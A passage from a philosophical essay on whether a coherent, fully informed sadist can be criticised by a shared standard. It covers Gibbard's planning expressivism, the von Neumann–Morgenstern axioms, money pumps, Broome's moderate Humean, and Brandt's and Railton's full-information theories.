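Shea also points out that judging what Ann and Bob should do jointly is different from judging what each of them should do. It is unclear what plan the joint judgement could express, because nobody can plan for being two people at once. Neither difficulty arises in the dispute over Victor's end, which concerns one person choosing from one set of options. But if Ruth asked what she and Victor should do together, Gibbard would have to explain what her question meant.

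### What each planner may say of the other

In "Impasse and Objectivity", a chapter of *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard discusses disputes that no amount of reflection would settle. Daskal reports that Gibbard allows for "constitutional impasse", in which two planners would still disagree after idealisation. Gibbard therefore doesn't define the right act as the one an ideal judge would choose, since two such judges might choose differently.

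Ruth can still say that Victor ought not to aim at suffering and that he is mistaken about what is worth wanting. Railton quotes a passage in which Gibbard says that crazy plans, even if coherent and free of factual error, amount to "vastly mistaken views of what, in itself, is good". Ruth can also call her verdict true. On a minimalist theory of truth, calling a claim true says no more than the claim itself, so an expressivist who has explained what it is to think cruelty wrong has also explained what it is to think it true that cruelty is wrong. Victor can likewise say that Ruth ought not to have the aims she has, that she is mistaken about what is worth wanting, and that his verdict is true.

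Ruth can accept, as a piece of psychology, that Victor's end is right by his norms and wrong by hers. A relativist would say that there is nothing further to settle. This account is not relativist, because whether to live by Victor's norms if one is Victor is a further question, and Ruth's answer is no. Her answer does not depend on her own attitudes, since she can plan not to cause suffering even if she comes to love it.

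Daskal shows that if Ruth's judgement covered only people with her own mental constitution, she and a friend who both condemned Victor would be planning for different cases, so they wouldn't really be agreeing. Victor would be planning for a third case, so he wouldn't be disagreeing with either of them.

Ruth also has to decide how to assess the way Victor reached his view. Gibbard illustrates this with Socrates and his wife Xanthippe. Suppose Socrates, reflecting in ideal conditions, would choose the hemlock, and Xanthippe, reflecting equally well, would choose escape. When she asks what to plan if she is Socrates, she thinks he should trust his own ideal judgement, which favours the hemlock. But when she asks what to do if she is Socrates, she trusts her own ideal judgement and decides to flee. She then holds that Socrates planned as he should have but did the wrong thing. Ruth could similarly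 say that Victor judged as he should have but was still wrong.

Daskal argues that Xanthippe should not combine these verdicts. Any reason she has to trust Socrates on what to plan is also a reason to trust him on what to do. And if people could endorse a plan and reject the planned act, without revising either opinion, plans would no longer be decisions about what to do. I find this objection to the split verdict persuasive, but Ruth can accept it without approving of Victor. It gives her reason to take the harsher view that he should not have trusted the reflection that led him to his end.

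### Conversational demands and parochialism

Gibbard held in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* that someone who calls a thing rational also makes a conversational demand, pressing her listeners to share her state of mind. His *Reply to Commentators* adds that people won't believe a speaker if they think she is insincere or has no way of knowing what she asserts, and that this holds for normative claims as well as factual ones. Victor knows that Ruth is sincere and has every fact right, but he doesn't regard her as a good judge of what to want, so he has no reason to take her word for all this. If she kept insisting, she would be using pressure, as Railton's boss does. A bystander who trusted her judgement, however, might reasonably accept what she said.

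Victor might also accuse Ruth of parochialism, meaning that she trusts her own judgement, or that of people like her, just because it is theirs. Gibbard discussed a similar case in 1990. His imaginary Greeks believe in perfecting human capacities, and think the neighbouring Scythians would best do so as warriors. They also think each community should reason for itself. When the Scythians do that, they become peaceful hedonists. The Greeks can then say that the Scythians reasoned properly but reached a mistaken view, which respects their independence without endorsing the result.

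Daskal replies that the Greeks cannot consistently recommend independent thought to the Scythians and reject the peaceful life it leads them to. The Greeks value independent thought only because it perfects people. If it leads the Scythians away from perfection, the Greeks have no ground for recommending it. If it is the best way for the Scythians to perfect themselves, the Greeks should accept the peaceful life that results.

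Ruth has a better answer to the charge. It would apply if her plan for being Victor were just to follow her actual self's advice. Daskal compares such plans to the advice to buy low and sell high, because Socrates in his cell could not tell whose "actual self" was meant. Ruth can instead base her plan on what agony is like for the person in it, which Victor knows as well as she does, without referring to herself. The charge returns only if someone asks why she counts agony against an act when Victor counts it in favour, and then each of them can rely only on intuition.

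### Would wider agreement help?

Almost everyone would side with Ruth, and she might hope that this agreement supports her view. Schroeder distinguishes high-, medium- and low-octane explanations of why people share plans. High-octane explanations appeal to the meanings of words, but Schroeder holds that these meanings do not settle that torture for fun is wrong.

Low-octane explanations, such as his evolutionary one, identify what caused people to share a view but don't support the view itself. For most of history, people agreed that they owed less to those far away than to those nearby, a view Schroeder considers almost certainly false. Evolution may explain that agreement as well as it explains the agreement about torture.

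Schroeder illustrates medium-octane explanations with noughts and crosses. Players end up with similar strategies because anyone who wants to avoid losing can see that some strategies do worse than others. He thinks people similarly agree about the meanings of words because anyone who used "steal" to mean "give a gift" would have trouble communicating. Explanations of this kind also justify the agreement, but only to people who have the relevant goal. Victor has no goal that his cruelty frustrates, so nobody can use such an explanation to persuade him.

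Gibbard would also look for a medium-octane explanation of agreement about meaning, but he says he does not know how to give one. Whether two people have communicated seems already to depend on what their words mean.

Schroeder also suggests that expressivists and their cognitivist opponents may each have a reasonable plan for how to use the word "ought". This puzzles Gibbard. If two people mean different things by the word, one can assert "No one ought to steal" and the other can deny it without their disagreeing about anything except words. This raises a doubt about whether Victor means the same thing by "ought" as others do. On Gibbard's account he does, since Gibbard says that people miss the point of the word when they don't see what they must do as bearing on what to do, and Victor sees that bearing and acts accordingly.

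### Egan's problem of fundamental error

An expressivist also has to explain how Ruth could think that she herself might be wrong. Simon Blackburn, another leading expressivist, suggested that in thinking this, she thinks some improvement in her outlook would lead her to give up her view. The improvement might be learning more, for example, or imagining other people's lives more fully.

Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that Blackburn's suggestion has an unwelcome result. A mistake is fundamental if the person who makes it would keep her view through every improvement. Ruth can think that Victor is fundamentally mistaken, because she can reject a view that he would never give up. But she cannot think this of herself, because on Blackburn's suggestion she would have to think that some improvement would change her mind, and no improvement would do so if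 her mistake were fundamental. She could therefore know, without examining any of her views, that she is immune to a kind of error that can affect everybody else.

The result is worse for ideal agents. Ruth and Victor have already made every possible improvement and still hold their current views. Ruth would therefore have to conclude that she isn't mistaken about anything, and Victor could conclude the same about himself by the same reasoning.

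Blackburn replied that he was explaining what people are doing when they think about their errors, not offering a theory of what an error is, so he need not say that a view is correct if it survives improvement. But Egan's problem is partly about what Ruth can think, so an expressivist still has to say what state of mind she would be in if she suspected herself of a fundamental mistake.

Gibbard's theory is more helpful here, because on it Ruth judges a plan mistaken by planning otherwise for the same situation. She can imagine having turned out like Victor and passed every test of reflection. Her plan for that case is still not to cause suffering, so she thinks she would have been fundamentally wrong. She can't think her current plan is wrong while she still holds it, but this is not a special problem for expressivists, since nobody can sensibly think both that it is raining and that they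 are wrong to think so.

The remaining thought is that Ruth might be wrong now. An ordinary person can think this about herself by being not fully certain and leaving other plans open. Ruth has ruled out every plan but one, so she has no such doubts. The planning theory accounts for humility better in ordinary people than in an ideal agent.

Railton regards a willingness to be wrong about even one's most central convictions as a sign of commitment to objectivity. He draws on Stevenson's warning against settling questions of value by definition. Suppose someone defines "valuable" as whatever brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number, and then learns that the happiest society would resemble Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A thoughtful person would want to ask whether such happiness is worth the sacrifices it requires, but the definition leaves them no way to express the question.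 Defining a correct view as one that survives improvement would likewise prevent Ruth from asking whether her improved view was right.

Gibbard agrees that concepts must leave such questions open, but he does not conclude that everything is open to doubt. He says he is certain that he mustn't torture a person for amusement. He adds that even if people found a complete view of how to live that was beyond doubt, they would still need to understand what it would be to doubt it. Ruth can understand such doubt as taking Victor's plan seriously.

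### Daskal's murderer

Daskal thinks that Gibbard's theory leaves out a kind of wrongness altogether. He argues that when people plan for being someone else, they should defer to an idealised version of that person, unless the person could recognise some other adviser as more trustworthy. His test case is Mortis, a psychopathic murderer who would still prefer to murder after ideal reflection and can identify no better adviser than his ideal self. Daskal concludes, with some reluctance, that murdering is the thing for Mortis to do, and that it is also the thing for him to plan to do. Yet he thinks that it is still wrong. He calls this an innocent mistake of mental constitution, because Mortis is incapable of recognising what is wrong with murder. ("Innocent" doesn't mean that Mortis is blameless. It means only that there is something to endorse in what he does and something to condemn.)

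If Daskal is right about what to plan, Gibbard seems unable to express this last judgement. He might say that people who think Mortis wrong plan to resent him. But Daskal imagines Portis, who has the same mental constitution as Mortis. Someone planning for the case of being Portis would defer to Portis's ideal self, who sees nothing to resent. Plans for guilt also fail, because Mortis's ideal self would not recommend guilt. Someone who condemned the murder and someone who wholeheartedly endorsed it could then have exactly the same plans. Daskal concludes that expressivists may have to settle for explaining most normative judgements and give some of the others a descriptive analysis.

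The weak point in the argument is the rule about deference. Gibbard can require himself to get up early for the case of being someone determined to stay in bed, and Ruth can likewise plan not to murder for the case of being Mortis. A plan must describe situations in terms that the person in them could recognise, but "if you enjoy killing people, don't kill them" meets that condition, because Mortis knows that he enjoys it. He would see no point in following the plan, but that shows only that he disagrees with it. If Ruth plans this way, she never comes to think that murder is both wrong and the thing for Mortis to do.

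Rejecting the rule does create a problem for her. She has to say that Victor should not trust his reflection, even though it is as informed, vivid and coherent as her own. Her reason is that it leads him to want people to suffer, but whether he is wrong to want that is the point in dispute.

Own-standard criticism is therefore still possible, and it is more than a statement of whose side Ruth is on. She can hold that Victor is wrong, that it is true that he is wrong, and that he would be wrong even if everyone came to share his end. But she cannot show him this from anything he already accepts. If, as Daskal believes, Mortis's act is wrong in a way that appears in nobody's plans for what to do or feel, she would need reasons-based criticism to point it out.

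## Do the axioms of decision theory rule out any ends?

The story of Ruth and Victor has so far assumed that both are coherent. Decision theorists state the most exact account of coherent preferences as a set of axioms. If those axioms excluded an end like Victor's, Ruth could criticise him by a standard they share.

### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of axioms in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery in which it has probability 1. In modern notation, L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M means that she prefers L to M. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives her L with probability p and N otherwise.

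| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both |
| Transitivity | If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If she ranks M between L and N, she prefers some mixture of L and N to M, and prefers M to some other mixture of them. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N |
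| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. | For 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N |

People act in line with continuity when they cross a road to get a better lunch. They prefer the better lunch to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to being run over, but they accept a tiny chance of being run over. Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

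Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If a function u represents her preferences in this way, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Choosing between these functions is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

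*Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an online introduction by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, illustrates the difference between utility and money. A person with no money can have a million dollars for certain or a 50% chance of three million. The gamble pays more on average, 1.5 million dollars. But suppose that for her, having nothing has a utility of 0, one million has 1000 and three million has 1500. The gamble's expected utility is then only 750, so she takes the certain million. These utilities represent her preferences, not amounts of happiness. Victor's utility function can therefore give suffering a high number even though he doesn't seek any pleasure in it.

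The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought pleasure was the only good. Gibbard comments that results of this kind make Bentham right "at least formally", because a consistent agent acts as if she were promoting the good on some scale. But the scale need not measure pleasure, and Victor's, for example, measures suffering.

### Reversing an agent's preferences

Suppose Ruth's preferences, ≽, meet the axioms, and Victor's preferences, ≽\*, are the reverse of hers, so that L ≽\* M if and only if M ≽ L. Then Victor's preferences meet the axioms too.

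- Completeness: Ruth likes at least one of any two lotteries at least as much as the other, so Victor does too, with the order reversed.
- Transitivity: if L ≽\* M and M ≽\* N, then N ≽ M and M ≽ L. Ruth's preferences are transitive, so N ≽ L, which means that L ≽\* N.
- Continuity: if L ≻\* M ≻\* N, then N ≻ M ≻ L. Ruth therefore prefers some mixture of N and L to M, and prefers M to another such mixture. Victor ranks these the other way round, which gives him the two mixtures he needs.
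- Independence: L ≽\* M if and only if M ≽ L. This holds if and only if pM + (1 − p)N ≽ pL + (1 − p)N, and so if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽\* pM + (1 − p)N.

Reversing the preferences only changes the sign of the utility function. If u represents Ruth's preferences, −u represents Victor's, and so does 1 − u, because adding a constant doesn't change which preferences a function represents. The theorem allows multiplication only by positive numbers because multiplying by −1 would turn a benefactor's utilities into those of a Caligula.

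Suppose there are three possible outcomes: people flourish, things stay as they are, or people suffer.

| Outcome | Ruth's utility | Victor's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 0 |
| Status quo | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suffering | 0 | 1 |

Because the status quo has a utility of 0.5 for both Ruth and Victor, both are indifferent between it and an even chance of flourishing or suffering. Now suppose each can choose between act A, which leads to flourishing with probability 0.8 and to suffering with probability 0.2, and act B, which keeps the status quo. For Ruth, A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for B, so she picks A. For Victor, A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for B, so he picks B. They agree about the probabilities, both do the arithmetic correctly, and neither breaks an axiom.

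Agents other than Ruth and her mirror image can also meet the axioms. Whatever numbers we assign to outcomes, ranking options by expected utility produces preferences that meet all four. We could give the highest number to a complete count of the blades of grass in a garden, and give no weight to agony on a future Tuesday, as a man Derek Parfit imagined does.

The axioms do exclude some ways of holding an end. Ruth would violate the continuity axiom if she wanted a small improvement to the world but refused any gamble on it that carried a chance, however tiny, of someone being tortured. Victor would violate it too if he refused any chance, however tiny, of letting one victim escape, no matter how much extra suffering he could bring about elsewhere. It is debatable whether such absolutism is irrational. If it is, the fault is in how the agent trades one outcome against another, and a benefactor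 can have it as easily as a sadist.

### Why should an agent obey the axioms?

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, traces to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and has a cup of tea. A dealer offers her cocoa for the tea and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers cocoa to tea. He then offers her coffee for the cocoa and a penny, and finally tea for the coffee and a penny. She accepts each time, and ends up with the tea she started with and three pennies fewer. The dealer can repeat this until she has no money left.

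The argument depends on assumptions about how people choose. Filipović points out that someone who settles for the first acceptable option will not go round the circle, and cites a review of more than a hundred studies that found no evidence of people with incoherent preferences being pumped. But if the woman always takes what she prefers, she pays three times for nothing, and by her own preferences she would rather have kept the pennies. This is a shared-standard criticism because she need not accept anyone else's view of what is worth drinking.

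The same criticism doesn't apply to Victor. He prefers suffering to the status quo, the status quo to flourishing, and suffering to flourishing, so his preferences don't form a circle. He might pay a dealer to move him from flourishing to the status quo, and then from the status quo to suffering, but he would then have what he most wants and would pay nothing to go back. Ruth would find these purchases appalling, but by his own preferences Victor would not have wasted any money.

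People with ordinary ends can also have incoherent preferences. Portmore (2018), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting for a large payment, but he may never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one and the money. Yet he would much rather stay at 0 than end at 1,000, where he would be in such pain that he would gladly give back his fortune.

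The self-torturer wants only money and comfort, but his preferences are cyclical. As Portmore notes, many theorists condemn such preferences because they expose him to a money pump. Telling him to acquire better preferences does not help much, since he may be unable to change them and still has to decide what to do this week. Portmore argues that even if rationality consists only in satisfying one's preferences, he is not always required to advance to the next setting on his device. At some settings he could advance only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, and Portmore holds that nobody ought to do what she could do only in that way.

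### Russian roulette

Many people doubt independence more than transitivity. Gibbard defends the orthodox theory with a case from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber pistol, but you can pay to remove it. You decide on the most you would pay. Then you learn that the pistol holds four bullets, and you can pay to remove only one. Most people say they would pay less than before.

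According to orthodox theory, you should pay more to remove one bullet from four than to remove the only bullet from a pistol that holds one. The four-bullet game gives you the same chances as a game in two stages. In the first stage, the pistol holds three bullets and you cannot pay to remove any, so your chance of surviving is 1/2. If you survive, you play again with two bullets, and this time you can pay to remove both. Your overall chance of survival is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 if you plan not to pay, as with four bullets, and 1/2 if you plan to pay, as with three. Assuming that money matters to you only if you live, removing one bullet from four is therefore worth as much to you as removing both bullets from a pistol that holds two. That is surely worth more than removing a single bullet, since you empty the pistol in each case and two bullets are more dangerous than one.

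The step from the two-bullet game to the four-bullet game relies on Independence, which requires that your preference between facing two bullets and paying to empty the pistol stay the same when you add a one-half chance of dying first. Someone who rejects Independence can end up acting against her own plan. Suppose she would pay at most £1,000 to remove one bullet from four, but £3,000 to empty a pistol that holds two. At the start of the two-stage game, someone asks whether she will pay £2,000 to empty the pistol if she reaches the second stage. She says no, because her overall chances of survival are the same as in the four-bullet game. But if she reaches the second stage, she pays, even though she has learned only that she is in the situation she planned for.

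Gibbard thinks that Peter Hammond, an economist who has studied such sequences of choices, offers the clearest case that departures from the orthodox theory are incoherent. He concedes that experts disagree and that he has left part of the argument unfinished. His main point is that anyone who keeps the popular answer must give up some other strong intuition. She must deny that emptying a pistol of two bullets is worth more than emptying it of one, hold that something matters besides her chance of surviving and how poor she will be if she survives, or hold that it matters whether she decides before the first stage or after it.

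The argument assumes that the player wants to survive and gives her no reason to want this. Someone who ranked death above every other outcome could still satisfy the independence axiom.

### Broome's objection

These arguments seem to suit the Humean view well, since they imply that a pattern of preferences can be irrational even if no single preference is. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that rationality does not restrict preferences at all. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational on its own, but thinks that some combinations are. She accepts that people should prefer effective means of achieving their ends (though some philosophers question even this), and that their preferences should be consistent, for example by being transitive. But Broome argues that anyone who tries to be a moderate Humean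 must either become an extreme one or give up the Humean view.

His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when he chooses between mountaineering and staying at home, he picks mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. His preferences are circular, yet they seem reasonable.

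Maurice can reply that he is comparing four outcomes, not three, because staying at home is harmless when he could have gone to Rome but cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. He ranks the harmless stay at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the cowardly stay at home. Described this way, his preferences are not circular.

Such redescriptions are often sensible. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) recounts a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two desserts, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. Nobody would call the guest irrational for caring about being polite as well as about which fruit they get.

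But anyone with circular preferences can make the same move. Filipović describes Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can count Fiat when the alternative is Renault and Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen as different outcomes. He can then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, which removes the circle. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no set of choices.

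Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. One is to count outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they please but require them to be indifferent between some of them. Either rule could let Maurice distinguish his two ways of staying at home without letting Herb distinguish his two ways of owning Fiat shares. But both rules imply that some preferences are irrational because of what they are about, which a Humean denies.

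The money pump does not help the Humean, because a dealer can exploit Maurice even after the redescription. While Maurice is at home, the dealer offers him a mountaineering trip. Staying would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays to go. He then pays to swap the mountains for Rome, and pays again to swap Rome for home. Broome replies that this doesn't show Maurice is irrational, because the dealer changed what Maurice had, as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović objects that the dealer knows nothing that Maurice doesn't know, so this pump seems as fair as any other. Either the pump is unfair, and money pumps don't support transitivity once outcomes include the rejected alternatives, or it is fair, and satisfying transitivity doesn't protect people from being pumped.

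### Humean answers

James Dreier accepts that Maurice may redescribe his options, but argues that transitivity still constrains him. If Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must also prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that last choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Dreier calls preferences between such options non-practical. But Maurice can still imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask whether he would like it better than mountaineering. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

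Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. She would not prefer a harmless stay at home to mountaineering, so she fails Maurice's test, though her choices seem just as reasonable as his. Dreier could answer that in her case Rome should be split into two options, and that she passes the test if she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou accepts that Dreier could extend the test in some such way, but objects that people would then have to check many imaginary comparisons. This would burden Mauricette but not ideal agents, who have already settled every comparison.

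Filipović objects instead that Herb can pass the test too. He may well prefer Fiat shares offered beside Renault shares over Volkswagen shares, and have all the other non-practical preferences he needs.

This seems less damaging than Filipović thinks. He stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return. Fiat shares bring the same return whatever is offered beside them, so that objective gives Herb no basis for ranking them differently when the alternatives change. A moderate Humean can criticise him for doing so without ruling any end irrational. If Herb instead cares for its own sake which shares are offered together, his end is bizarre but his preferences are consistent, and a Humean should say so. Broome is still right that an observer who knew only what Herb chose, and not what he cared about, could never show that he had violated transitivity.

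Mamou's own defence of the Humean starts earlier, with how the choice is described. Decision theorists assume that a description already includes everything the agent cares about, and only then ask whether her preferences are consistent. Maurice may say that cowardice matters to him or that it does not, but he cannot say both. Once he has decided, transitivity restricts his preferences. On this view, a separate theory has to settle how to arrive at the right description. Filipović answers that Herb would include the neighbouring shares in his description, so almost any pattern of choices would still count as consistent unless the separate theory restricted what people may care about. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean might succeed at the stage of describing the choice.

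Filipović prefers not to split outcomes at all. He counts staying at home as one outcome, whichever alternative Maurice turned down, and concludes that rational people may sometimes have intransitive preferences. If he is right, rationality requires even less of Victor than the axioms do.

Even if Broome is right, his rules don't show that Victor is irrational. They only determine when people may prefer one outcome to another at all, and flourishing and suffering differ in a way that makes some preference between them rational, since Ruth's is. To criticise Victor, one would need a further rule about which of the two to prefer. Broome could base such a rule on his view that a difference in goodness is what justifies distinguishing two outcomes. If reason can require indifference between equally good outcomes, one might ask why it should allow a preference for the worse of two unequal ones.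 But this further rule would rely on a view about which outcomes are good.

The axioms cannot supply that view, even for theorists who apply them to goodness. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) discusses the proposal that utility measures how good outcomes are rather than how much anyone prefers them. On this reading, "better than" must satisfy the axioms. But by the reversal proof, if "better than" satisfies them, so does "worse than". So someone who knew only that a scale satisfied the axioms could not tell whether it ran from bad to good or good to bad.

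### Nozick's further conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick looked for a position between the bare axioms and a list of approved ends. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he starts with conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and adds many more. On his account, a rational person also wants, other things being equal, her preferences to meet those conditions, and she wants whatever she needs to make choices at all, such as staying alive. She does not adopt goals she knows she cannot reach. She would keep her desires if she learned what caused them. If she prefers one thing to another, she has a reason for the preference, has a reason to want to have it, or would reverse it for a small gain.

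Some people who meet the axioms would fail these conditions. A man might aim to meet Napoleon, or find that he wants to be a surgeon only because his father used to frighten him, and no longer want to have that desire. Victor meets the conditions, because he can reach his goal, he knows where his desire came from and still has it, and he wants to stay alive and coherent so that he can go on causing suffering. Even the ideally coherent anorexic seems to meet them. She gives up her life, and with it her ability to choose, but the condition about staying alive applies only when other things are equal, and for her they are not.

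The condition about reasons is more promising, but it depends on what counts as having a reason. If a reason must be some further end that the preference serves, neither Ruth nor Victor has one for an ultimate end, and both should be ready to switch for a small gain. If an agent has a reason whenever they count some feature of an outcome in its favour, Victor can cite the victims' agony just as Ruth can cite their relief. Ruth meets the condition and Victor fails it only if a reason counts for or against an end regardless of what the agent desires. Nozick's condition would then be a form of reasons-based criticism, and Ruth would first have to show that such reasons exist.

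## Would full information bring agents to the same ends?

The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, not what she may prefer. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test that a single desire can fail. He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Ruth and Victor already have all the facts, so if such exposure brought every agent to the same ends, nobody like Victor could exist.

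### Brandt's test

Brandt named the process "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at moments when they bear on what she wants. These facts must be supported by the science of her day and publicly available evidence. Nobody may influence her with praise, threats, moral language or an expert's prestige. Brandt wanted to criticise desires without relying on anyone's view of what is worth wanting, so he allowed the process to use only facts and logic.

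Brandt took the mechanism from the psychology of learning. People come to like or dislike many things because they associate them with other things they already like or dislike. Suppose a dog bit a girl when she was three, and she has hated dogs ever since. Each time she pictures a friendly dog and reminds herself how few dogs bite, she thinks of a dog without the pain she learned to expect, so the association weakens and her dislike fades. Psychologists call this extinction. He expected it to remove many desires people had picked up from false beliefs, untypical experiences or the attitudes of those who raised them.

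Some desires are too deeply rooted to fade when a person reflects on the facts. A man who went hungry as a child may hoard food all his life, however often he reminds himself that the shops are full. Brandt accepted that a desire like this counts as rational despite its regrettable history, because facts and logic have influenced it as much as they can.

The same mechanism explains why agents who start with different desires may end with different ones. Suppose Ruth and Victor have no attitude yet to a certain hospital. In a crude model, each time they vividly picture it relieving pain, their liking for it moves a tenth of the way towards their liking for the relief of pain, which is 1 for Ruth and −1 for Victor. Over three exposures, Ruth's liking for the hospital rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, while Victor's falls to −0.1, −0.19 and −0.271. If they continue, hers approaches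 1 and his approaches −1. They learned the same facts and their likings changed by the same rule, but the results differ because each new liking depends on one they already had.

Exposure might still bring people's ends closer together, since most people have similar likings to begin with. Brandt thought many people have some benevolence that would survive the test. But this convergence depends on what people happen to be like, and Victor differs from most people.

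Victor can vividly imagine another person's agony without disliking the fact that the other person is in agony. Agony might seem a special case, because to imagine it vividly he must feel something of it himself, and nobody likes that feeling. This may be why many people cannot bear to hurt others. But the feeling makes him dislike being in agony himself, and it doesn't follow that he must dislike other people's being in it. A skilled torturer, for example, knows very well how much his victim hates the pain, and relies on that hatred.

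### Railton and Lewis

Railton developed a related theory of what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse because it is hard to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, and Railton takes this to show what is good for Lonnie.

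Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because the two may need different things. For instance, Lonnie would benefit from a guide to local illnesses, but Lonnie-Plus already knows its contents.

David Lewis proposed a similar theory of value in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes wants them but does not value them. Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

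Neither theory implies that all fully informed agents would agree. Railton's theory is about what is good for a particular person, and Victor-Plus might want the real Victor to succeed. In Lewis's theory, what counts as a value depends on whom "we" includes. If "we" means the speaker and people like her, Ruth can say that suffering is not a value, and Victor can say that it is, without either being mistaken. Lewis recognised that his theory would make values relative if people turned out to differ in this way.

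### Facts that corrupt or disgust

Gibbard objects in the first chapter of *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* that vivid information does not always improve what people want. An honest official who turns down bribes might start taking them if he pictured in detail what the money could buy. Someone who enjoys eating with friends might permanently lose the desire to do so if he kept vividly in mind what was happening inside their bodies. By Brandt's test, the official's honesty and the other man's desire to eat with friends would then be irrational, since neither would survive exposure to the facts.

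Neither man has a false belief that the facts could correct. The official already knew that money buys pleasant things, and the diner already knew that people have intestines. A defender of Brandt could say that such facts are not relevant, or that the official should also picture the harm that corruption does. Both replies may be sensible, but they require judging which influences on a desire are good, and Brandt had hoped to avoid relying on such judgements.

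In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman pointed out a further difficulty. People can represent the same fact vividly in different ways. A photograph of one starving child and a map of the whole famine may both be accurate, but they can make the same viewer want to do different things. If so, the question of what a person would want if she vividly grasped the facts has no single answer until someone chooses how to present them.

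In his Tanner Lectures, Gibbard grants that people may reasonably think the ideal conditions for judgement include taking in full information vividly and being alert, engaged and dispassionate. He treats what a person would judge in those conditions as a psychological question, but whether the conditions are ideal as a planning question, because to call them ideal is to plan to trust the judgements one would make in them.

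He illustrates this with a father on a riverbank after two canoes have capsized. The father can save either his own daughter, who was in the far canoe, or two children of strangers, who are nearer. Suppose Gibbard finds that in certain conditions he would judge that the father ought to save his daughter. This is a fact about Gibbard, and he can conclude from it what the father ought to do only if he also plans to trust judgements made in those conditions. Once he has that plan, he can follow it and make the judgement now.

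The extra step may be so uncontroversial that nobody notices it. A driver who is late for work ought to stop if she will otherwise kill a child, and nobody asks for an argument. Gibbard allows that people might one day be equally sure about which conditions to trust. Hard moral questions would then become questions for psychology, although the findings would still not logically entail the answers.

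Ruth's plan for what to do if she were Victor does not include trusting his reflection. A theorist who simply defined the right ends as those that survive full information would therefore be asking her to accept a plan she has already rejected.

### Could one mind hold all the information?

Full information may also be impossible. Brandt's critics first addressed theories on which the best life for a person is the one she would choose if she knew what all her possible lives were like. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) notes that these theories closely resemble theories about reasons for action, although philosophers had mostly discussed the two separately. The same objections therefore threaten both.

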